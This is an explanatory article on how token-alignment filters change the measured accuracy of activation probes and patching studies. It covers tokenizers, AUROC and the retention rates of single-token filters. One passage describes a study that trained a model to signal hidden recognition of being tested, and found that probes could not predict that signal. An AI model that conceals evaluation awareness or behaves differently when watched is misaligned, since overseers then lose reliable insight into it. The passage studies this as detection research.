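# How dropping examples to align tokens affects the reported accuracy of activation probes

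## What a probe reads and why studies align their examples

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the internal states a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers train probes to detect wrong answers, dishonest replies or requests for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the deployment of misuse probes in Google's Gemini models. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its internal states anyway.

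Many probing studies report a score for only part of their data. The event of interest, such as the word that answers a question, begins at a different place in each text, and researchers often drop texts in which it does not fall at the position they plan to probe. This can raise or lower the probe's score.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text by statistical criteria, and the splits need not follow meaning. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the example of "table", which can enter a model as one token or as the pair "ta" and "ble". A small difference in spelling can change the number of tokens. In multilingual BERT, an older language model, "Hamburg" is one token but the French "Hambourg" is two (*Multilingual LAMA*, 2021).

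The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which at the start encodes only the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back in. The glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives this running vector its usual name, the residual stream. The activation h(l,t) is the vector the model computes at layer l for token t. (Some studies take the output of one component of the layer instead of the running total.)

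The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and produces one vector per layer for each token, so a 20-token reply yields 640 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A probe that takes one vector per reply uses only one of those 640.

It matters which token's activation the probe reads, because attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions, lets each position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the sentence "The capital is Hartford", the activation at "capital" is therefore the same whatever city follows. The model predicts the next word from the activation at "is", and the activation at "Hartford" exists only once that word is in the text. Similarly, knowledge about a multi-token name is often found at its last token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) suggests this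 is because a model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" before it has processed "Needle".

### The linear probe and its score

A linear probe turns one activation into one number:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight, and adding b gives the score. For an activation of only two numbers, (2, 0.4), with weights (0.5, −1) and a constant of 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. The sigmoid function then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.67. If the result exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe assigns the example to the positive class.

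A probe's weights come from labelled examples. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let a model answer questions freely and labelled each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They then fitted a logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe, to activations from those answers, without changing the language model. Because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by chance, researchers measure its accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used in the fitting. For most of their datasets, Orgad and colleagues used 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing.

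Two measures of success are common in this literature. Suppose a probe scores six held-out replies, giving the three correct ones 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the three wrong ones 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1.

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the right side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe misclassifies the correct reply that scored 0.4 and gets the other five right, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

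AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Three correct and three wrong replies make nine pairs of one correct and one wrong reply. The correct reply scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.4 and the wrong reply scores 0.45, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) proves that this area equals the probability defined above.

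Accuracy and AUROC react differently to the mix of examples. If each wrong reply occurred ten times, accuracy would rise to 32/33, or 97%, though the probe would be no better at telling right from wrong. The AUROC would stay at 0.89. Sameni shows that changing the class balance alone does not change the ROC curve, provided the scores within each class keep the same distribution. A filter that removes particular kinds of correct or wrong replies changes those distributions, so it can change the AUROC too.

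### One question, three replies

Orgad and colleagues illustrate their work with the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" A model might reply in any of these ways:

- "Hartford"
- "The capital is Hartford"
- "Connecticut lies in New England, between New York and Rhode Island. Its capital city is Hartford."

All three are correct, and a probe for correctness should give all three a high score. The answer itself is the target event, meaning the thing the probe should detect or read at, and its first token is the onset. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the onset is token 1 in the first reply, token 4 in the second and token 18 in the third. A rule that reads the same place in every reply picks up quite different things:

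| Reply | First token | Fourth token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hartford" | Hartford | none | Hartford |
| "The capital is Hartford" | The | Hartford | Hartford |
| The long reply | Connecticut | New | the final full stop |

No column contains the answer in all three replies. The last-token column comes closest. By the last token the model has also processed the whole reply, but in the long reply that token is a punctuation mark. If the model had gone on to describe the city's insurance industry, the last token would be even further from the answer.

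If the tokenizer splits the city's name into "Hart" and "ford", the answer has two activations, and at the first the text could still turn into "Hartley". Orgad and colleagues probed the first and last answer tokens separately and detected errors better from the last. But even the last token of a split word isn't always a good substitute for the whole word. Busigin and Pinter took words that normally form one token, split them artificially, and measured how close the model's late activation came to that of the intact word. In the closest fifth of cases, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the most distant fifth.

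A badly chosen position can make information look absent when the model has it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe had to tell short-term from long-term choices. It first read a newline that the chat format places at the end of every prompt, and its accuracy at the best layer was about 93%. Reading the last token of the choice instead raised that to 99.2%, with the same filter. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, found a larger effect when they probed two models' reasoning for the next move of an agent in a grid. In one of the models, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, but positions that a label-free measure had picked out as rich in information about direction beat random positions by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer.

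### Choose, combine or drop

A linear probe needs one vector per example. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) arranges these vectors in a table with one row per example, taken at one layer and one token position. Because replies differ in length, researchers must decide what goes into each row.

One solution is to choose a position, either by applying the same rule to all examples or by finding the relevant token in each. The aim is position alignment, which means taking every example's activation from a token with the same role, such as "last token of the answer", or at least the same index. Tokens at the same index can have different roles, as the fourth tokens of the three replies do.

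Another is pooling, which combines activations or probe scores from many tokens into one score for the sequence. The simplest linear probe in the comparison by Kramár and colleagues averages w·h over all tokens. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also tried the maximum and a weighted average. Pooling keeps every example, but in the long reply above, a plain average gives "Hartford" only one nineteenth of the weight.

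The remaining option is to apply an alignment filter, a rule that removes examples whose target event does not fall where the analysis needs it. A filter that requires the answer at the first token would keep "Hartford" and remove the other two replies, a retention rate of one third. With multilingual BERT's vocabulary, a filter that requires a one-token answer would keep "Hamburg" and remove "Hambourg", although both words name the same city and the model may encode equally much information about it.

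Researchers have good reasons for dropping examples, and doing so can remove distortions as well as introduce them. Busigin and Pinter, whose main experiments transplant activations from one run of a model into another, exclude every word that the tokenizer cannot represent as a single token, because they need the single-token version as a reference. Orgad and colleagues kept only questions for which they could extract a valid answer from the reply. Replies without one tend to be wrong, so a probe could have scored highly by recognising them as non-answers.

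### The question about the score

With any such filter, the score on the kept examples may be higher than the score on all the examples in the study's stated scope.

In the example of six scored replies, filtering can raise or lower the probe's measured performance. If the filter removes the correct reply scored 0.4, accuracy rises from 83% to 100% and the AUROC from 0.89 to 1. If it removes the correct reply scored 0.9, accuracy falls to 80% and the AUROC to 0.83. The probe's weights are the same in each case. The size of the change depends on how many examples the filter removes and how much they differ from the rest. Sameni makes the general point that a classifier that does poorly over a whole population may still do well on part of it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) treats the score as a function of the probing dataset as well as the model and the probe, and says that the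 effect of the dataset's size and composition was "not well studied" at the time.

Two other familiar doubts about probes would remain even if a study kept every example. A probe may have learned the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this possibility in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving words random labels. A linear probe still reached 71.2% accuracy on those labels, compared with 97.2% on real parts of speech. Belinkov stresses that a probe may also find information in the activations that the model does not use to produce its output.

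Whether dropping examples inflates a probe's reported accuracy depends largely on which examples the study claims to be about. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, reads the final answer token and keeps a question only if the model gave both a right and a wrong answer to it and then judged each with high confidence. This filter selects for confidence and variability rather than position, and it leaves only 362 to 2,775 questions for each model and subject, out of pools of 5,549 in mathematics and 17,856 about films. But Lu says that the results describe a diagnostic subset and do not estimate how common such cases are in ordinary output. Because the claim covers only the kept questions, dropping the others does not inflate the reported accuracy.

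For their spam probe's test set, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly when asked. This filter is appropriate for their purpose, which was to measure how well the probe detects a concept when the model's own knowledge is right. But using the same score to predict performance on a whole inbox would mean applying it to emails the test left out, probably including many of the harder ones.

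Even once the claim is settled, scoring a probe on all examples requires choosing which token to read in the dropped ones. For example, a filter might keep only replies with the answer at token 1. To add back "The capital is Hartford", a researcher could read token 1, which is "The" in this reply, or find and read "Hartford". A low score at "The" would be weak evidence that the reply is hard to classify, because the model has not yet given its answer there. A fair comparison has to separate the difficulty of the dropped examples from the effect of reading them at the wrong token.

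## How studies fix the token position

Dimofte and colleagues group the usual ways of choosing a token position into fixed places, such as the end of the prompt, places tied to the information of interest, such as the answer, and combinations of many tokens. Circuit and patching studies, which intervene on activations to find the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, follow stricter conventions because they compare or average texts position by position.

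| Convention | What the data must satisfy | Examples that cannot satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The prompt has an end | None |
| Chat-template token | The prompt uses the chat format | Raw text without the format |
| Last generated token | The reply is finished | Replies cut off by a length limit |
| nth generated token | The reply has at least n tokens | Shorter replies |
| Last token of a name or answer | The name or answer occurs and someone can locate it | Refusals, replies with no clear answer |
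| Template with one role per index | Every text has the same number of tokens in the same order | Words that split into more or fewer tokens |
| Template with a few shared roles | One token fills each role | Names of several tokens |
| Matched pairs | Both texts have the same token offsets | Pairs whose differing words have unequal token counts |

### The end of the prompt

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes reading the last token as the standard choice in probing. When that token ends the prompt, the model begins its reply from that token's activation. Every prompt has a last token, so this rule drops no examples.

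If all prompts end in the same word, the rule also stops a probe from scoring well by recognising words. Goel and colleagues gave five models chains of arithmetic steps in which an earlier answer was right or wrong, and trained probes to detect the wrong answers. In the embedding layer, where an activation encodes only the token itself, the AUROC at the last token was exactly 0.500 for every model. One layer later it was 0.38 to 0.41 higher, so the probes could only be using information that attention had carried forward from the earlier answer.

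The rule's weakness is that attention may carry forward only part of what the probe needs. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* measures this loss directly. The researchers raised accuracy from about 93% to 99.2% by moving the probe from the chat format's closing newline to the last token of the choice, just before the final end-of-turn marker. They held out 60 of the 300 pairs for testing, so the number correct rose from roughly 112 to 119 out of 120.

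No text had to be dropped to align the tokens, because the choice always came at the end of the turn. The difference between the two classes' average activations also grew, from a length of 2.62 at the newline to 30.30. The paper calls the difference at the newline essentially noise. That seems too strong, because the probe there was already accurate, so the information had reached the newline in a weaker form.

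Some of the gain may also come from the words themselves, since different choices end in different words. At the final token of the choice, accuracy was already about 80% in layer 0, before the model had done much processing. But the same probe scored above 95% on a second set of texts with different vocabulary, so it had learned more than which words typically end each choice.

Probes sometimes do better at a template token. In another experiment in the same study, probes had to detect whether a chain of arithmetic contained errors. At layers 24 to 31, they reached about 95% at the word "assistant" in the chat format, compared with about 93% at the last token.

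### The nth generated token

A researcher can also count tokens from the start of the reply. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, did this while testing whether small numerical differences between runs of a model upset its probes. Three models read film reviews or text messages and generated 20 more tokens for each. Khatri trained separate probes at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens to classify the review as positive or negative, or the message as spam or not. For the linear probes, the accuracies in per cent, averaged over four layers, were:

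| Task | Model | Last prompt token | 5th generated | 10th generated | 20th generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Gemma-3-4B | 85.5 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Film reviews | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 83.5 | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| Film reviews | Qwen3-8B | 86.2 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Spam | Gemma-3-4B | 97.7 | 96.5 | 93.4 | 91.0 |
| Spam | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 91.1 |
| Spam | Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 96.5 | 93.7 | 91.6 |

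Accuracy falls at every step in every row. A pooled comparison at the final layer used only texts for which two runs had produced the same tokens. In that comparison, accuracy fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 91.7%, 89.5% and 87.7% at the next three positions. All four positions use the same examples, so the drop is due only to the choice of token.

But the labels here describe the prompt, which was complete before the model generated anything. The figures therefore measure how much harder it becomes to read a property of the prompt from later tokens, not what happens when a fixed index misses an event in the reply. In that case, accuracy might well rise with the index, because more replies would have reached their answer by that token.

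The loss also depends on the type of probe. On the spam task, linear probes lost 6 to 7 points between the prompt and the 20th token, while small neural networks with three hidden layers lost about 3. Much of the information was evidently still present at token 20 in a form that a linear probe could not use. On the film reviews, the neural networks lost about as much as the linear probes.

Researchers cannot match a token index to an event if they do not know where the event begins. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to write a section sign in its response if it recognised that it was being tested. In their formal definition, recognition can start at any step of the generation, and the sign can follow at any later point in the response. They tested probes on activations from 11 points across the prompt,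 the reasoning and the response, all before the sign, and none reliably predicted that it would appear. Because the moment of recognition is hidden, it is hard to tell how much the choice of positions contributed to this result. The probes may also have contributed, since Donnelly and colleagues built them on the original model, before training it to write the sign.

### A position tied to the event

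The alternative is to find the relevant words in each text and read the activations at those tokens. Dimofte and colleagues cite the last token of the entity's name as a common choice for probing facts about people or places, and the tokens of the exact answer for probing correctness. The chosen tokens then play the same role in every text, though their index varies.

This convention works for names of any length, since every name has a last token. A researcher who supplies the names can locate them automatically and keep every example. Free-form replies are harder to handle because a person or another program must first find the answer, and some replies don't contain one.

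Problems arise when a study wants the event at a known index and removes the texts in which it falls elsewhere. Take 100 replies, of which 40 give the answer at token 1. There are three ways to handle them:

- Read token 1 in all 100 replies. Nothing is lost, but in 60 cases the probe reads a word that comes before the answer.
- Keep only the 40 replies that begin with the answer. The probe always reads the answer, and the retention rate is 40%.
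- Locate the answer in each of the 100 replies, which keeps both the examples and the event but takes more work.

Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time when it reads an answer and 60% of the time when it reads an earlier word. If the answer comes after the fixed index in 60 of 100 replies, the probe scores 72% on all 100 and 90% once those 60 are dropped. This 18-point gap would appear even if the dropped replies were no harder than the others when the probe reads the right token, so it can't be used to measure their difficulty.

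Training a probe at one kind of token and applying it at another is also risky. Dimofte and colleagues trained probes on the punctuation marks that end sentences in a model's reasoning. The probes were accurate at those marks but transferred poorly to other positions. So a probe trained only on replies that begin with the answer may fail on "The" in "The capital is Hartford" partly because its training data included no tokens of that kind.

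### Templates with shared roles

Circuit studies usually use texts written to a single pattern, which avoids the need to search for an event. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of alignment in such texts. In full alignment, all texts have the same number of tokens, and each index has the same role in all of them. In partial alignment, the texts share only certain roles.

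Their example of full alignment is a task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue it with a two-digit number greater than 32. Only the noun, the century and the start year change between sentences.

The pattern works only for years that the tokenizer splits into two pairs of digits. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps common years such as "1700" as single tokens, so the model never receives "17" followed by "00" in ordinary text. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded all single-token years. They also excluded the highest and lowest remaining start year of each century, so that every sentence would have at least one right and one wrong continuation. They count 768 valid years among the 900 from 1000 to 1899, or 85%.

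This filter keeps the task valid, because if "1700" were a possible answer, the model would have to produce a sequence that cannot occur in its training data. But the filter ties the dataset to one tokenizer. Haklay and colleagues could not run the task on Llama-3-8B because its tokenizer is incompatible with the set-up. The same template can therefore keep most of its examples for one model and none for another.

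Partial alignment is more permissive. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is known as indirect object identification. The sentences came from 15 templates, so a given index could hold a verb in one and a conjunction in another. Five single-token roles were common to all of them:

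- the indirect object ("Mary")
- the first mention of the subject ("John")
- the token after that mention
- the second mention of the subject
- the last token of the sentence

Wang and colleagues kept each role to one token by drawing names, places and objects only from single-token words. This filter is easy to overlook because it excludes multi-token words before any examples are created, so there is no count of dropped sentences.

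Single-token answers are also easy to score, because the researcher only has to check the model's next prediction. With a three-token answer, the researcher would also have to decide, for example, whether a correct first token followed by a wrong second one counts as a success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task partly because it is easy to score.

### Why patching and circuit studies need alignment

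A probe needs one suitable vector from each text. Activation patching needs two texts whose positions correspond. In the usual procedure, the researcher runs the model on a "clean" prompt and saves its activations. The model then runs on a "corrupted" prompt that leads to a different answer, and during this run the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The result shows how far the replacement restores the original answer:

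recovery = (y_patched − y_corrupted) / (y_clean − y_corrupted)

Here y is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other. If y is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the replacement, recovery is 3/4, or 75%.

If a word in the corrupted prompt takes one more token than the word it replaces, every later token shifts by one position. Replacing the activation at a later position, such as 60, then inserts one word's activation where the model should be processing its neighbour. If the answer changes, the cause may be the information in the activation or the fact that it was inserted at the wrong position.

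The temporal-preference study keeps token positions comparable in three ways. It uses a model that never writes a separate block of reasoning, since blocks of varying length would shift the positions. For one experiment, the researchers wrote 320 prompts of exactly 34 tokens, each with a 7-token goal such as "cook a warm dinner for the family" or "become a top chef in the city". For longer prompts of unequal length, they matched section headings and other landmarks across prompts and interpolated between them. If a section runs from token 40 to 44 in one prompt and from 40 to 48 in another, token 42 in the first corresponds to token 44 in the second.

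Another reason circuit studies align their texts is that they average activations over many of them. To switch off a component, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with an average taken only over other sentences from the same template, so that the average would preserve the grammatical role of the position. If the position had held a verb in some sentences and a conjunction in others, averaging would have erased the role as well as the names.

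One way to avoid the problem is to add up a component's effects over all positions. Haklay and colleagues show that a connection's total can then be near zero even if it pushes strongly towards the right answer at one position and away from it at another. They ranked connections in the indirect-object task with and without this cancellation, and the two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries. Lists made by a single method from different samples of the data differed in 3.9%. They propose labelling spans of tokens by role, which allows texts of different lengths.

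The main defence of alignment is that if two texts differ only at one known token, any difference in the model's behaviour must start there. Hanna and colleagues built their comparison texts by changing only the last two digits of the start year to "01", which kept the noun, the century, the length and the position of every other word fixed. When an activation from the "01" text weakens the model's preference for later years, they can trace the change to the start year. With freely written sentences, the change could also come from a different noun or a different distance between the two years.

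Goel and colleagues make a similar argument for probes. Their right and wrong versions share the same problem and steps, so a probe cannot score well just by recognising difficult problems. They acknowledge that the altered value may differ from the original in its digits, unit, size or length, all of which correlate with the label. To test whether the probe depended on such cues, they trained it on four kinds of error and tested it on a fifth, and report that it still detected the errors.

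This defence is convincing when the aim is to find where in the model a particular difference takes effect, as in patching studies. It does not show that the same activations would be equally informative in texts that cannot be paired, and the number of usable pairs can be small. The temporal-preference study obtained 71 pairs for its patching experiment from 4,588 generated prompts. These figures do not give a retention rate for alignment alone, because one counts pairs and the other counts single prompts, and because the study also required the model to respond differently enough to the two prompts in a pair. It needed this second filter because the formula for recovery divides by the difference in response.

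## Which examples the filters remove

In the studies below, alignment filters keep anywhere from under 1% to 100% of examples, depending on the tokenizer, the language and how many words in each example have to pass. None of these studies trains an activation probe. Some test what language models predict and others patch their activations, so the accuracies in this section are those of language models. The retention rates apply more directly to probing, because a probing study that used the same filter on the same texts would lose the same examples.

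### Single-token answers

A common filter keeps only facts whose answer is a single token. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues used it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) for LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements such as "Dante was born in", to be completed with "Florence". They call LAMA a probe, but it measures how often a language model ranks the right word first and involves no classifier.

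Their reason was that longer answers complicate the measurement. To generate several tokens, a researcher has to choose how many candidate answers to track, how to correct for length and how strongly to discourage repetition. Petroni and colleagues argue that these choices "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure". Generating several tokens was also an open research problem for models such as BERT, which fill a blank using the words on both sides of it.

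The single-token rule removed whole relations as well as individual answers. Petroni and colleagues left out two of the five relations in one of LAMA's sources because most of the answers for those two have several tokens. They also made all the models choose from a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens, since picking the right word from 800,000 candidates is harder than picking it from 30,000. Every model therefore answers the same questions, but each answer has to be a single token for every model.

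*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports that keeping only single-token names removes 27% to 32% of country names, depending on the BERT tokenizer. In MedLAMA, the biomedical benchmark that *Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced, only 2.6% of the names are single tokens.

The loss also varies between languages. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, collected facts in 23 languages and kept answers of any length. They counted how many answers are single tokens for multilingual BERT, and these counts give the retention rate that a single-token filter would have had:

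| Language | Facts | Single-token answers | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilokano | 4,053 | 2,099 | 52% |
| English | 45,684 | 18,903 | 41% |
| Spanish | 37,065 | 13,463 | 36% |
| Russian | 26,265 | 3,391 | 13% |
| Greek | 13,034 | 742 | 6% |
| Chinese | 23,142 | 210 | 0.9% |
| Bengali | 9,383 | 53 | 0.6% |

Over all 23 languages the rate is about 25%. Jiang and colleagues note that languages with a lot of text tend to have more single-token answers, but the table has exceptions. Chinese has far more text than Ilokano, a language of the Philippines, but would lose almost all its examples. Multilingual BERT splits Chinese into individual characters, so a one-token answer has to be one character long. Ilokano uses the Latin alphabet and probably shares many names with English and Spanish. The Ilokano facts may also be about better-known people and places, because the benchmark could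 only include those that have a name in Ilokano.

### Are multi-token answers harder?

At first sight, X-FACTR gives a clear answer. The English version of BERT was right on 31.2% of single-token facts and 5.9% of multi-token facts. Its accuracy on all the English facts was 17.9%, so a benchmark that kept only single-token answers would have reported a score 13 points higher. (All these figures are averages over relations.)

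But a model can fail on a long answer because it doesn't know the fact or because the method for generating several tokens works badly. Jiang and colleagues tried many methods on the same model and facts. Three of them gave these accuracies, in per cent, for multilingual BERT in English:

| Method | All facts | Single-token | Multi-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill all blanks at once | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
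| Fill the most confident blank first, then revise | 13.7 | 19.4 | 7.5 |
| Most confident first, with a search over several candidates | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

Single-token facts lead by 17 points with the simplest method but trail by nearly 2 points with the last one. The order also reverses in Chinese under some of the confidence-based methods. The model's knowledge is the same throughout, so the size and even the direction of the gap depend on how the researcher generates the answer.

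Much of the difficulty is in choosing the length. The methods generate one candidate answer for each possible number of tokens and select the one with the highest model confidence. To complete a statement about the language Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in, the simple method gave "Spanish", while the method with the best multi-token score gave "his own words". When Jiang and colleagues supplied the right number of tokens, accuracy rose by a relative 75% on average across languages.

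These results support Petroni and colleagues' concern about extra settings. They also mean that we can infer little about BERT's accuracy on multi-token facts from its 31% on single-token facts.

Frequency might explain part of the accuracy gap between single-token and multi-token answers. Tokenizers usually give common words their own tokens, and a model sees common words more often in training. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT was more accurate when its training text mentioned the answer more often, but they did not find the same for the subject of the fact. They tested only single-token answers, so their correlation can't show why longer answers do worse. Jiang and colleagues did not compare single-token and multi-token answers of equal frequency. To test whether frequency matters here, a study would need to make that comparison and give the model the right answer length.

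### What newer benchmarks do

BEAR avoids the restriction by using a fixed set of possible answers. Wiland and colleagues insert each answer into the sentence and compare the probabilities of the completed sentences, so an answer can have any number of tokens. Other researchers, such as Orgad and colleagues, let the model reply freely and then look for the answer, but they lose replies that contain no valid answer.

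Researchers still use the single-token rule when they need the probability of one specific prediction. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) applies it in PROBCT, which tests whether a model's predictions are logically consistent. For example, a model that accepts "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". PROBCT is unusually informative about filtering because the researchers created the examples first and reported how many remained after each step.

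They began with 2,000 examples of each of five logical relations. A language model acting as judge then removed any that were ungrammatical, ambiguous, obscure or false. Finally, the single-token filter removed examples in which a word to be predicted had more than one token. The percentages show how many of the judged examples passed this last filter:

| Relation | After judging | Gemma-3 | Llama-3 and Qwen3 |
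|---|---|---|---|
| Forward implication | 1,049 | 514 (49%) | 369 (35%) |
| Transitivity | 1,091 | 486 (45%) | 307 (28%) |
| Mutual exclusivity | 1,468 | 975 (66%) | 781 (53%) |
| Negation consistency | 956 | 956 (100%) | 856 (90%) |
| Spatial exclusivity | 915 | 897 (98%) | 739 (81%) |

Some of the differences arise because some types of example have more words that must pass the filter. A negation example uses the same word in both sentences, such as "dog" in the claims that something is a dog and is not a dog. A forward implication example needs two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". If 70% of words were single tokens and the two words in each example were independent, 49% of the two-word examples would pass.

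The type of word matters too. Spatial exclusivity also uses two words, such as "Germany" and "France", yet 98% of its examples remain with Gemma-3. This loss looks much smaller than the losses for country names with BERT's tokenizers, but the lists of places differ, and the judge had already removed obscure places from PROBCT.

### Different tokenizers, different test sets

The filters keep more examples for Gemma-3 than for Llama-3 in every relation. Gemma-3's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it can include more whole words. The two models' scores therefore come from different test sets, although both started with the same 2,000 examples. Llama-3 and Qwen3 have identical counts for all five relations, which suggests that the filters kept the same examples for both.

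On forward implication, the largest Gemma-3 model was more consistent than chance on 45.2% of its 514 examples. Llama-3.1-8B reached 50.0% and Qwen3-8B 69.6%, each on 369 examples. If those 369 are all among Gemma's 514, then 145 examples were kept only for Gemma. Gemma passed about 232 examples in total, but the published totals do not show how many of those were among the 145. Its score on the shared examples could therefore be anywhere from 24% (87/369), if it passed all 145, to 63% (232/369), if it failed them all. Llama's lead over Gemma might disappear on a common test set, but Qwen's would remain.

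Comparisons between models of the same family avoid this problem, because Richardson and colleagues use the same filtered set for all of them. On forward implication, the smallest Gemma-3 model scored 79.7% and the largest scored 45.2%, a difference that a change of examples cannot explain.

LAMA's shared vocabulary also makes comparisons between model families fair, but adding a model can remove examples from the test set and can't add any, because an example is kept only if it passes the filter for every tokenizer. Researchers can instead report two scores for each model, one on all the examples its own tokenizer allows and one on the examples that all the models share.

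### Verb forms that differ in one token

Patching studies often need pairs of texts that differ at a single token. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to find the parts of a model that match a verb to its subject. Each prompt contains a verb and a pronoun, and the model supplies the present-tense form. In languages whose verbs change with the subject, they kept a verb only if the two compared forms were identical up to the last token.

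Their Spanish examples show how the rule works, with a dot marking each boundary between tokens:

| Verb | "I" form | "You" form | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| comer (to eat) | como | comes | Kept |
| meter (to put) | met·o | met·es | Kept |
| esconder (to hide) | es·con·do | es·con·des | Kept |
| conocer (to know) | con·oz·co | con·oces | Dropped |

"Conocer" is irregular (a regular "I" form would be "conoco"), but it fails because its forms already differ at the second token and have different lengths. The filter's rule depends on how the tokenizer splits the forms, not on whether the verb is regular. The highly irregular forms "soy" ("I am") and "eres" ("you are") pass if each is a single token. A regular verb fails if the tokenizer keeps one of its forms whole and splits the other.

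Gidi and colleagues do not report what share of verbs the filter removed or compare the rates for regular and irregular verbs. They started with 56 to 23,782 verbs per language and ended with 96 to 2,400 prompts for each combination of language and model. The share of verbs kept cannot be calculated from these figures, because one verb can supply several prompts and a second filter removed prompts for which the model produced the wrong form.

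Gidi and colleagues included a language for a given model only if at least 50 prompts remained after filtering. Together, the filters completely removed Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh from the original 34 languages. The cause could be awkward token splits, the models' poor command of these languages, or both.

The filter also does not apply equally to all languages. A Swedish verb has the same form for every subject in the tested contrasts, so it has no pair of endings to align. The study therefore compares filtered verbs in languages with verb agreement to unfiltered verbs in languages without it. Gidi and colleagues also found that English resembled the languages with agreement more closely in the third person singular, where English verbs do change. This makes it less likely that the overall pattern comes only from the filter's selection of verbs.

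### Aligned tokens and correct answers

Many patching studies require both correct answers and aligned tokens, and the final sample size does not show which requirement removed more examples. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to separate the effects of the two requirements for some of its models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. The list of weights is called a code, and different codes can describe the same activation about equally well. The paper tests whether interventions built from different codes have the same effect.

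Most of the experiments use pairs of sentence beginnings such as "The teacher near the doctor" and "The teachers near the doctor", where the model should prefer "is" after the first and "are" after the second. A pair is kept only if each word starts at the same token index in both sentences, the model gives the right answer to both, and the autoencoder reproduces the activations closely enough to leave the model's top prediction unchanged. The last check applies to a code that the researchers built as a demanding alternative to the ordinary one.

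| Pairs remaining | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 384 | 64 | 1,984 |
| With aligned tokens | 300 | 60 | No separate count |
| After the answer and reconstruction checks | 98 | No separate count | 337 |
| Eligible for the test of constructed codes | 62 | 32 | 252 |

With the larger of the two autoencoders that the study used for Llama, alignment removed 84 of the 322 dropped pairs, or 26%. For Gemma-2-2B, it removed 4 of 32, or 13%. The other checks removed most of the dropped pairs in both cases. For Gemma-2-9B, the filters kept 13% of pairs overall, but the counts don't separate the pairs removed by alignment from those removed by the first group of other checks.

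This division depends on the order of the steps. Alignment came first, so a pair with misaligned tokens counts as an alignment loss even if the model would also have answered it wrongly. Both sentences in a pair must pass, which also makes the checks stricter than they would be for single sentences. One Gemma-2-2B pair dropped out of a comparison because the reconstruction changed the predictions for one of its sentences by 0.025 on the study's scale, above the limit of 0.02.

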